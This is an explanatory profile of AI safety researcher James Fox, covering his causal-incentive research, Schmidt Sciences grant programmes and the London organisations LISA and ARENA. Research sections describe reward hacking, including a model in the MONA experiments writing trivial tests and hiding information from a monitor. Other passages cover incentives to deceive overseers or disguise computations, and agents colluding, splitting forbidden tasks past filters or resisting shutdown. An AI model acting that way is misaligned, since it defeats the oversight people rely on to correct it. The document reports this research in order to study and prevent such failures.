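# James Fox: causal games, agent incentives and AI safety field-building in London

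## Who is James Fox, and what does he do now?

James Fox is a computer scientist who works in AI safety, a field that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. He leads a programme at Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, that funds universities and non-profit organisations to study the safety of the most advanced AI models. His own research, which he did mainly at the University of Oxford, combines the study of cause and effect with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices. Before joining Schmidt Sciences, he helped to run two London organisations, the research centre LISA (the London Initiative for Safe AI) and the training course ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator).

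### From physics to AI safety

Fox began in physics. In his University of Oxford profile, *James Fox*, which dates from the last year of his doctorate, he lists an MSci in Natural Sciences (Physics) at Christ's College, Cambridge, and two summers working for the ATLAS particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. He also lists work for several start-ups and for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats of human extinction. He gives no dates, so the order of the jobs is uncertain. The Oxford profile mentions only working for the start-ups, but his Schmidt Sciences staff biography, also titled *James Fox*, states that he "helped found" several. Neither page names any of them.

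Fox joined a doctoral programme in autonomous intelligent machines and systems at Oxford, with funding from EPSRC, the UK's public funder of engineering and physical science. His thesis, *Causality and strategic reasoning* (2024), aims to combine causal and strategic reasoning in a single formal framework, which he calls causal games. It is dated Hilary term 2024 (January to March), and the university's archive received it on 15 October that year.

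Schmidt Sciences lists Fox's supervisors as Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, and Michael Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate of Oxford. In his thesis, Fox names only Wooldridge and Abate as supervisors and thanks Everitt as a mentor. Everitt was probably an informal supervisor, since he worked closely with Fox and co-founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, which Fox joined.

The thesis relies on a few terms that can be explained using two petrol stations on the same road. Each station is an agent, meaning a person, firm or AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, here profit. Each has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the information it has, such as "charge five pence a litre above today's wholesale cost". The two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither station could raise its profit by changing its own policy while the other's stayed the same.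 An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the stations, because both might earn more if both charged more, but the first to raise its price would lose customers.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Here, arrows would run from the wholesale cost to each station's price, and from both prices to the number of drivers who stop at each station. An intervention changes a variable from outside the system, as when a regulator fixes one station's price at £1.40. Observing that a station chose £1.40 itself is different, because its choice suggests that wholesale costs are low, while a price fixed by the regulator does not. A counterfactual states what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. For example, if 300 drivers stopped yesterday at £1.50, a counterfactual could state how many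 would have stopped at £1.40.

Ordinary causal models work poorly here because a station may change its policy when it learns that the regulator has capped its rival's price. A forecast that holds the old policy fixed will then be wrong. Fox and his co-authors designed causal games for such cases.

In London, Fox became research director of LISA, which provides shared workspace for academic, industry and non-profit researchers. *James Fox*, his profile on the charitable funding website Manifund, lists him in that post. He asks there for money to keep the centre running and to start a research fellowship. He also directed the fourth run of ARENA, a four- to five-week machine learning course for people entering AI safety.

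Fox is a Senior Science Associate at Schmidt Sciences, where he leads the Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Public sources date his move there only to within a year. A job advertisement for a chief executive of LISA, with applications due on 24 February 2025, named him as research director, and his biography was on the Schmidt Sciences website by February 2026. Michael Belinsky was in charge of the programme when Schmidt Sciences launched it in February 2025 with 27 projects. It was then called AI Safety Science, and Fox's biography still uses that name.

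### The Science of Trustworthy AI

Schmidt Sciences gives an economic reason for the programme on the programme's main page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. The leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have less commercial reason to fund basic safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are shared by everyone or take a long time to arrive. The foundation therefore treats this research as a public good and funds universities and non-profits to do it. The page features 46 projects, 19 of which concern inference-time compute, the computation a model does to work through a problem when someone uses it. The other 27 range from defences against prompt injection (attacks that plant instructions in the text a model reads) to a project on multi-agent safety that uses dynamic games, which is close to Fox's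 own subject.

Schmidt Sciences begins its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, by complaining that frontier AI development "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". Developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good properties emerge. The foundation grants that the results are impressive, but says researchers have limited ability to predict how a model will behave in conditions unlike its training.

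The foundation's explanation is based on a gap between the objective that developers supply in training and what the model ends up pursuing. It defines a model's "goal" as whatever its behaviour reliably steers toward across contexts, including under pressure. That goal can differ from what people wanted because of misspecification, where the stated objective fails to capture their intention, or underspecification, where many solutions satisfy the objective on familiar data and training happens to settle on one that fails elsewhere.

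Suppose developers reward an assistant whenever users approve of its answers. Approval is an imperfect stand-in for helpfulness, so the objective is misspecified. But even if every approved answer in training was also helpful, the assistant could have learned either "be helpful" or "win approval", because both rules fit the data equally well. The difference would appear only later, when a user wants to hear something false.

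The foundation cites studies of AI systems that flatter their users, deceive them, or exploit loopholes in their tasks as evidence that such failures already happen. It adds that existing remedies, which developers mostly apply after the main training run, improve behaviour in familiar conditions but often fail in new or hostile ones. The evidence that these failures happen is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of them. A model might flatter people because it has something like a stable aim of winning approval, because of shallow pattern-matching, or because the prompt cast it in an obliging role, and a remedy for one of these causes may not work on the others. The foundation concedes this, and one of its own research questions is when "goal" is a useful description for predicting behaviour.

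Three aims follow from this argument. The first is to characterise and forecast misalignment, the mismatch between how a system behaves and what people intended. Researchers would work out how to measure the mismatch, why training settles on one solution among the many that fit, and which early signs predict later failures. They would also study a question in Fox's field, about when a model's internal representations support causal reasoning and planning with counterfactuals. The foundation leaves open whether a richer internal picture of the world would make a model more robust or mainly better at getting round constraints.

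The foundation's next aim is to develop measurements and interventions that work outside the conditions in which researchers devised them. It wants tests that measure the intended property (construct validity), predict behaviour in real use (predictive validity), and stay informative once developers start optimising against them. It is also looking for interventions that change what a model learns, since a model can give better answers while the causes of its behaviour stay the same.

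The remaining aim covers cases where a human supervisor cannot simply check the work, either because an AI system outperforms the supervisor or because many AI systems interact. For systems that outperform their supervisors, the foundation is interested in methods that help a weaker supervisor oversee them, such as breaking a hard task into pieces that a person can verify, or having models debate in front of a judge. Most research on these methods has been theoretical, and the foundation wants experiments that show when they work and when they fail.

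Schmidt Sciences set a deadline of 17 May 2026 and offered one- to three-year grants of either up to $1 million or from $1 million to $5 million or more. It said it preferred the larger grants and collaborations among several laboratories. Successful applicants could also request computing time, help from software engineers and credit for commercial models, which partly addresses the difficulty of studying frontier AI from a university. The foundation said it commonly rejects proposals for new tools or benchmarks that lack a credible argument for their validity.

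It is hard to tell how much of this is Fox's own thinking. He posted the call and the agenda under his name on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, but the text is nearly identical to Schmidt Sciences' official version. The foundation says that experts in academia, industry and non-profits informed the agenda, and it names no individual author. Fox leads the programme behind the document, but its arguments are best credited to the foundation.

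### The call on multi-agent safety

On 11 June 2026 Schmidt Sciences and four partners opened a separate call, worth up to $10 million, on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the partners as Google DeepMind, the non-profit Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Schmidt Sciences manages the operations, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Fox has been one of the call's public representatives. Heaven interviewed him for *MIT Technology Review* alongside Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's research on safety and alignment (*Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, 2026).

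Most safety tests cover one model at a time, and most of today's teams of agents work for one "principal", the person or company that deploys them. The call concerns what happens when agents with different principals meet on shared digital infrastructure, where they might negotiate, trade and pass instructions to one another with nobody in charge of the whole. Schmidt Sciences argues in its full research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, that safeguards on individual agents may miss dangers that arise from these interactions. For instance, agents could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, each of which passes the safety filter of the agent handling it. The foundation's other concerns include collusion through hidden channels, joint resistance to shutdown, and failures that spread from agent to agent.

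Three recent documents inspired the call. Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" considers the possibility that highly capable AI will arrive as a network of specialised systems rather than as a single system. ARIA's "Scaling Trust" argues for infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without intermediaries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" argues that populations of agents fail in ways that single agents do not.

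Shah told Heaven that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet". That may be fair as a remark about how few people work on the problem, but the ideas are old. The agenda traces its ideas to work by Minsky in 1986 and a 1995 publication by Jennings and one of Fox's supervisors, Wooldridge.

The partners invited proposals in four areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic, repeatable environments, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can study populations of frontier agents over long periods. Schmidt Sciences calls the lack of these the first major bottleneck, because without them nobody can easily compare results in the other areas.
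- The science of agent networks: how the traits of individual agents produce the behaviour of a population, and when a group starts to act as a "collective agent", with abilities or goals that nobody could predict from its members.
- Agent infrastructure: stress-testing the systems by which agents prove their identity, acquire reputations and make commitments. Methods that suit people may fail here, since an operator can copy, alter or delete an agent at will.
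- Oversight and control: detecting collusion, tracing a failure back to particular agents, and limiting the damage, for example with circuit breakers that steady a volatile network.

Among its many exclusions, the call rules out "toy systems", including classical game-theory settings such as repeated matrix games and simple auctions, unless applicants have a credible method for extending their results to agents that use language, tools and memory in realistic environments. Theory in the style of Fox's thesis could qualify, but only with such a method. The call also excludes solutions that rely on one principal controlling every agent, an assumption that would remove the problem to be solved.

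Grants come in two tiers, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, and last one to two years. At the maximum sizes, $10 million would pay for ten of the larger projects or 33 of the smaller. Heaven points out that Google DeepMind's own research teams have far larger budgets. Shah answers that academics can look further ahead than industry laboratories do. In June he thought that agents were only a few months from spreading through the economy in large enough numbers to make the risks a real concern, and he wanted to get ahead of that moment. But applications are due on 8 August 2026, awards are expected in the autumn and projects can last two years, so many of the findings would arrive in 2027 or 2028.

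Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants to its Science of Trustworthy AI call in summer 2026. As of early December, neither call appears to have a public list of winners. The foundation's home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, had news up to 28 October but no such list. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reported a $300,000 grant in April, but it came from the programme's 2025 round and went to Aylin Caliskan to study whether language models, like people, reason toward conclusions they already favour.

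## What does Fox's research offer AI safety?

Much of Fox's published research came out of the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members use causal models to study why AI systems behave as they do. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, Fox's mentor, founded the group in late 2020, according to an announcement by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Carey was then based. The group says its purpose is to design "safe and fair AI algorithms".

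Fox worked mainly on the group's software and on settings with several agents. He is the first author of PyCID, a Python library for analysing causal models of agents, and he co-wrote the paper that introduced causal games. Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed the core theory of incentives without him, and *Agent Incentives* (2021) sets out its definitions and proofs.

He also helped to explain the theory to others. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, gave a tutorial at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where Fox taught the parts on modelling agents and on multi-agent systems. The same year he co-wrote *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of blog posts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

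The series treats agency as a matter of cause and effect. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues argue that an agent's goals cause its behaviour. Harm, deception and obedience are causal too, since each concerns how one party's actions affect another. The researchers hope that a causal theory of these concepts will help designers avoid risky systems and help regulators decide what counts as evidence of safety.

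### What an agent gains from knowing and controlling

In the post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that a causal graph of an agent and its environment can show what the agent would benefit from knowing or controlling, even if nobody fully understands how the agent works. Their example is Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn with a sprinkler. He has seen the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and he wants the grass to be green.

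| Incentive | Meaning | Graphical test for a single decision | Mr Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent would do better if it knew the variable before deciding | Information can flow from the variable to the payoff, given the decision and everything else the agent observes | Weather and forecast, but not the newspaper |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the decision | Arrows lead from the variable to the decision, once useless observations are removed | Weather and forecast, but not the newspaper |
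| Value of control | The agent would do better if it could set the variable | Arrows lead from the variable to the payoff, once useless observations are removed | Weather, forecast and grass, but not the newspaper |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent can influence the variable, and gains by doing so | Arrows lead from the decision to the payoff through the variable, or end at it | Only the grass |

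The test for value of information is the hardest to apply, because information can travel against an arrow as well as along it. Wet ground is evidence of rain, although it does not cause rain. In symbols, an observation $X$ is useless to a decision $D$ if

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

Here $U^D$ is the set of payoffs that the decision can affect, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes. The formula means that if someone already knew the decision and the agent's other observations, learning $X$ would tell them nothing more about those payoffs.

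The forecast passes because it is evidence about the weather, which affects the grass and which Mr Jones cannot observe directly. The newspaper fails because its only arrow leads to the sprinkler decision, and every route from there to the grass goes through either the decision itself or the forecast, both of which are already known.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that these tests are as good as any test that uses the graph alone. If a variable fails, no choice of probabilities and payoffs that fits the arrows can create the incentive, whereas at least one choice does if it passes. A pass is therefore only a warning that the incentive may exist, since a real forecast might be too inaccurate to be worth reading.

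The tests can reveal incentives that are easy to overlook. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their graph, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's grades, and gender influences neither. The predictor can have a response incentive on race even though race is not one of its inputs. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive but presumably makes the predictions less accurate.

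The method has two large gaps, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the series. It shows whether an incentive exists but not how strong it is. It also works best for one agent making one decision. With several agents, extra information can hurt the agent that has it, because a rival who knows the agent has it may act more cautiously. Fox and his co-authors designed causal games for settings with several agents, such as the two petrol stations, where one agent may change its policy in response to another.

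### Reward hacking and its remedies

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well in training without doing what its designers wanted. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, a post Fox co-wrote with Ward, Everitt and others, begins with a mild case, in which a human rater approves a summary that sounds credible but leaves out the main points. Fox and his colleagues worry more about systems that change the rater. For example, a recommender that maximises engagement can raise its score by altering its users' moods or preferences.

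In the graph, arrows run from the recommendation to the user's preferences and from there to the user's feedback, so preferences pass the test for an instrumental control incentive. To make this precise, the group imagines splitting the recommendation into two copies, one that affects the world only through the user's preferences and one with all the other effects. If changing the first copy would change the score, the system gains from influencing preferences. Ward and colleagues add that it is unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative.

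They then redraw the graph for four proposed remedies:

- Scalable oversight gives the rater an AI helper that points out errors. The path through the rater's preferences remains, and the system now also gains from deceiving the helper or colluding with it.
- Interpretability lets the rater judge the system's internal computations as well as its behaviour. This creates an incentive to disguise those computations.
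- Impact measures penalise the system if users' preferences differ from what they would have been under safe recommendations. The system then gains from preventing people from developing new interests.
- Path-specific objectives score the system as if its recommendations had left preferences at a baseline. It then gains nothing from changing them or from holding them still.

Only path-specific objectives remove the incentive to influence preferences. They do not prevent accidental harm, such as an echo chamber. They also require a causal model of how recommendations change people. When the post appeared, researchers had inferred such a model only in a toy environment.

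Later work on language models supports the warning about disguise. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) found that training models on preferences can make their step-by-step explanations less faithful to how they reached their answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both saw reward hacking in training runs, according to the forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*.

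The clearest use of the theory in training a language model is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Fox did not work on. It studies hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to take an early step that makes a later one easy to fake. The paper's method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will prove. The paper uses a causal graph to prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while an agent trained with the new method has none beyond the current step.

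In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. With the new method, it earned less reward in training but did better on the held-back tests. In another experiment, ordinary training taught the model to hide an applicant's nationality in its written reasoning about a loan, which let it evade a monitor.

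The method does not prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering the user, and it may rule out good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. The causal theory's contribution was also modest. The proof is short once someone has drawn the graph, and it makes precise the idea that a system has no reason to prepare a future hack if future rewards do not count. That idea is easy to state without a graph.

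### Measuring goal-directedness

All of this assumes that the system is pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, proposed a way to measure how far that is true. It drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

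$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The system's actual policy is $\pi$, and $U$ is a utility function, which scores how well each outcome meets the goal. The set $\Pi_U$ contains, for every achievable level of success, the most random policy that achieves it. Using the most random policies avoids unnecessary assumptions, and including every level of success lets a clumsy agent count as goal-directed. The last term is the accuracy of a random guess among the available actions.

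Suppose a mouse must go left or right to find cheese, and finds it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

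MacDermott and colleagues ran two small experiments on a laptop, using a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent earned 10 points on a goal square, lost 10 on a cliff square and lost 1 anywhere else. On 30% of moves, wind blew it an extra square towards the cliff.

In one experiment they mixed random moves into the agent's policy. Its score for pursuing the grid's own reward was 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50% and 0.008 with 90%. They also trained a neural network to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour, and the score for that function fell from 26.1 to 0.09. The network's scores were probably higher because it could fit the behaviour much more flexibly than a fixed reward.

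In the other experiment, the agent always played optimally, and the researchers widened the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by saying that success at an easy task is weak evidence of a deliberate aim. The neural network's score stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, as if only those counted.

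The measure has serious limits, most of which are listed in the paper that introduced it. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and calculating a score may take too much computation if that environment is complex. A low score may mean only that the researchers tested for the wrong goal. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can get the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the text it produces, which reveals nothing. Scores can also change when the system is in new situations.

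Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, soon helped to replace it with a measure for language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures, including this one, confuse motivation with ability. They instead asked how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

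They gave eight models tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. To estimate each model's full ability, they separately tested the skills involved, such as measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

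Newer models have replaced all eight, so the rankings are out of date, but the change of method still matters. The new formula needs no causal graph, but it measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and many safety concerns are about goals that nobody gave it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. They point out that if there is no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. MEG gives such a mouse a score of zero, meaning no evidence of a goal, so this is not a strong objection to it. Their question about how to describe the goal is harder to answer, because the same movements might show a desire for this piece of cheese, for any cheese or for relief from hunger, and the score depends on which of these the researcher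 tests. They add that when two mice compete, each must reason about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

### Who supplies the graph?

The main difficulty with the approach is that it requires already knowing the right causal graph and the agent's objective. Engineers know a good deal about a training process because they built it, which is why the analysis suited Farquhar and colleagues' work. But a graph of the training process shows only what an optimal policy would do. A trained language model may have learned something else, and once in use it interacts with people, websites and other agents that no one has put in a graph.

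The group has two replies, both in the 2023 tutorial. Fox presented one, a procedure for discovering agents by experiment. Researchers change how one part of a system works, let the other parts adapt, and record which ones do. A part that adapts is probably making decisions. But Fox and his co-authors later criticised this procedure in the goal-directedness paper as theoretical rather than practical, and noted that its results can depend on how the researcher labels the variables.

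The other reply is a theorem by Jon Richens and Everitt. If an agent responds optimally to a wide enough range of changes in its environment, it must have learned a causal model of that environment. An observer could in principle recover this model from the agent's choices, though only approximately if the agent is near-optimal. This suggests that very capable systems will contain the graph that researchers need, but real systems may not adapt well enough for anyone to extract it. Carey and colleagues conceded in the tutorial that learning causal models is hard and that the best AI systems did not seem to need them.

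*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how little an observer can infer when an agent's behaviour is known in only one setting. In one hypothetical example, a medical AI has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects its patients, and doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit all of the AI's past behaviour equally well but favour opposite treatments for the new patients, so no amount of further observation of the original patients would reveal which treatment the AI will choose. In other cases an observer can rule out some choices, especially if the new conditions were already common in the original setting.

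In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), other researchers had a language-model agent draw a causal graph of its own task, use it to choose actions and revise it as it learned more. People can inspect the graph, but a model that misunderstands the risks, or conceals its aims, could draw a misleading one. Researchers also still use the notation in theoretical work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

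Evidence is also growing that researchers will need to look inside the models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate simple mazes. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it collected the useless key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. A researcher who measured only the model's pursuit of the goal would have missed this tendency.

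Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. They found a rough map of the maze that included the model's own position and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is early evidence from one fairly small model, in mazes whose layout the researchers already knew. But the method offers a way to check what a model represents about its surroundings, which Bellot and colleagues had shown cannot always be inferred from behaviour alone.

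## What did he help to build in London, and did it work?

Fox took up field-building, strengthening a research field through training, funding, workspace and events, while he was still writing up his doctorate. He worked for LISA and for ARENA, which teaches its course in LISA's building. Nearly all the evidence about how well they have done comes from the organisations themselves.

### How LISA began

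LISA opened in September 2023, and Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced it in February 2024. By then it housed Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. ARENA used the building, as did the London extension of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Independent researchers and people working remotely for employers such as Oxford, Cambridge and Anthropic also had desks there.

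Fox was an early leader of LISA, but it is less clear that he was a founder. The announcement credits all 11 members of the team and advisory board, including Fox, with contributing significantly to its founding. In its 2024 funding request on Manifund, LISA calls Mike Brozowski, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith co-founders and Fox research director.

Fox led the centre with Brozowski, who ran operations. Fox was responsible for research priorities and strategy, and they decided with the advisory board who could join. The board consisted of leaders of organisations already in the building, so existing members helped to choose new ones. LISA also planned to award research fellowships. Fellows would meet Fox regularly for criticism and advice, and report on their progress every three months.

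### Why London?

In their announcement, Fox and his colleagues argue that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. Many researchers and engineers there wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit and founded an AI Safety Institute, and its immigration rules were easier for researchers than US rules. But few funders had paid for shared facilities.

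LISA's founders wanted to help the many strong researchers who finished MATS or a relevant doctorate and then struggled to find a job in AI safety because there were few openings. These researchers could work independently, but Fox and his colleagues thought that people are less productive alone. They could also start an organisation, but that would take months of legal and administrative work. LISA offered them desks, meals, colleagues and help with immigration. It also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and manages grants for a project that has no legal status of its own.

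The team also argued more generally for a centre of this kind. Researchers in AI safety do not yet agree on a basic framework, and the most useful approach may not exist yet, so LISA would support many approaches and expect some to fail.

Fox and his colleagues answer two objections in the announcement. One is that the best researchers would all leave for industry. They reply that they would count such a move as a success, that many lines of research have no support in industry, and that talented people with lucrative offers outside AI safety need an attractive place to work. The reply is reasonable, but it makes LISA's success hard to test, because the centre can claim credit whether researchers stay or leave.

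The other objection is that the AI Safety Institute had made LISA redundant. The team's answer is that the institute evaluates the most advanced models, whereas LISA would host fundamental research. These roles overlap somewhat, because Apollo also evaluates models and was one of the institute's partners. But LISA can still be justified, since a government institute does not provide desks for independent researchers or new charities.

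The team drew its plan as a causal graph, the kind of diagram Fox uses in his research. When Fox and colleagues posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that the chain from LISA's activities to safer AI had too many stages for such a fast-moving field. The reader added that the last stages relied on a single route, so one failure could break the chain. LISA replied to another reader but not to this one.

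LISA's early evidence of success is weaker than it looks. LISA listed five papers by researchers who worked mainly from its offices. One, *The Reversal Curse*, found that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". All five came out in September or October 2023, so the researchers must have done much of the work before the centre opened. LISA also reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Safety Institute had hired some of its residents, but did not say how many.

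Visitors praised the centre. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, says the British AI safety community was growing fast and that LISA was helping to speed this up. LISA chose which testimonials to publish, and Gleave is now one of its trustees.

### Money and leadership

In 2024 LISA asked funders for one of three annual budgets. The smallest, $1.22 million, would pay for staff and a basic office for 120 researchers, or about $10,000 per researcher. With $2.28 million, LISA could also subsidise space for independent researchers and new organisations. The full budget of $3.74 million would add ten research fellowships at about $100,000 each.

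Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, became a major supporter. Its first grant, of $237,000, came in November 2023. It later gave £563,600 for general costs, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI*, and a further £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). A separate grant of £640,000 over two years supported the coworking space. The four grants total about $3.4 million, less than LISA had asked for to run its full plan for one year.

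The fellowships may never have started. When LISA advertised for its first chief executive in early 2025, it described the coworking space as its main project and did not mention fellowships of its own. But the office had grown, and its individual researchers had ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities. The chief executive would manage five full-time staff and find more donors, for a salary of £95,000 to £125,000.

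Public sources do not make clear whom LISA appointed. Both of its previous leaders have left. Fox moved to Schmidt Sciences, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, lists Mike Brozowski as an operations specialist.

LISA has kept running since they left. It is a registered charity, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees, including Kidd and Gleave but not Fox. LISA's events calendar for 2026 includes two hackathons, a talk on automating safety research and a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, which more than 120 people had signed up for. The centre has also held *How can I make AI go well?*, an evening for professionals considering a move into the field.

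The building may now be too popular. In summer 2026, four of ARENA's 26 participants told ARENA that crowding had made it hard to concentrate. The crowding is good evidence that people want to work at LISA, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do better research there than they would elsewhere.

### The fourth ARENA course

Callum McDougall founded ARENA and wrote much of its teaching material. Fox directed the fourth course, which ran from 2 September to 4 October 2024. Chloe Li led the programme and designed the curriculum with James Hindmarch, while Gracie Green ran operations. They accepted 33 people from about 350 applicants after a coding test and interviews, three times as many as on the previous course.

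Each week had its own subject:

- Week one, which was optional, covered the basics of neural networks.
- Week two covered transformers, the design behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.
- Week three was new, and taught participants to build tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour in language models.
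- Week four covered reinforcement learning, including the use of human feedback to train language models.
- In week five, participants did projects of their own.

ARENA surveyed participants on the first and last days, asking for numerical ratings and written answers, which staff sorted into themes and counted. Participants rated their enjoyment of the course 9.1 out of 10, the teaching 8.3 and the value of being at LISA 8.9. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 10.2 weeks, about twice the length of the course. The benefit they mentioned most often was meeting talented people with similar interests.

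ARENA also reported problems. The team had announced the course only two months before it began and thought it had lost good applicants as a result. Some participants had poor housing far from the office. The 12 people who filled in a separate form rated the new week on testing models 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment, and the most common complaint was errors in the code.

By the end, four participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. Another 24 were applying for such jobs or planning to. Average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.7 to 8.2 out of 10, although two people became less sure.

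### Was it good value?

ARENA's impact report gave no costs, and a reader complained about this in the comments. The reader also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way for someone to find out that AI safety was the wrong career, when a hackathon could do the same.

In a reply apparently from Fox, ARENA called the course "among the most cost-effective technical AI safety training programmes". The reply says that ARENA selects its participants carefully and pays for their travel and accommodation but gives them no stipend, so each extra participant costs relatively little. It cites the four jobs and 24 job-seekers as strong results, and says that a hackathon introduces people to the field while ARENA gives them weeks of training. It does not support the claim about cost-effectiveness, because it does not give the course's cost or compare its costs and results with those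 of any other programme.

Another reader supplied a figure, a grant of £245,895. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) confirms the amount, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) dates the award to July 2024, two months before the course. If the whole grant went on this course and there was no other funding, the cost was:

$$\frac{£245{,}895}{33} \approx £7{,}450 \text{ per participant} \qquad \frac{£245{,}895}{4} \approx £61{,}500 \text{ per job}$$

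Neither figure measures impact. The cost per participant counts everyone equally, whether the course changed their career or gave them an enjoyable month. It also leaves out the wages participants gave up to attend and any benefit to the many people who use ARENA's free materials elsewhere.

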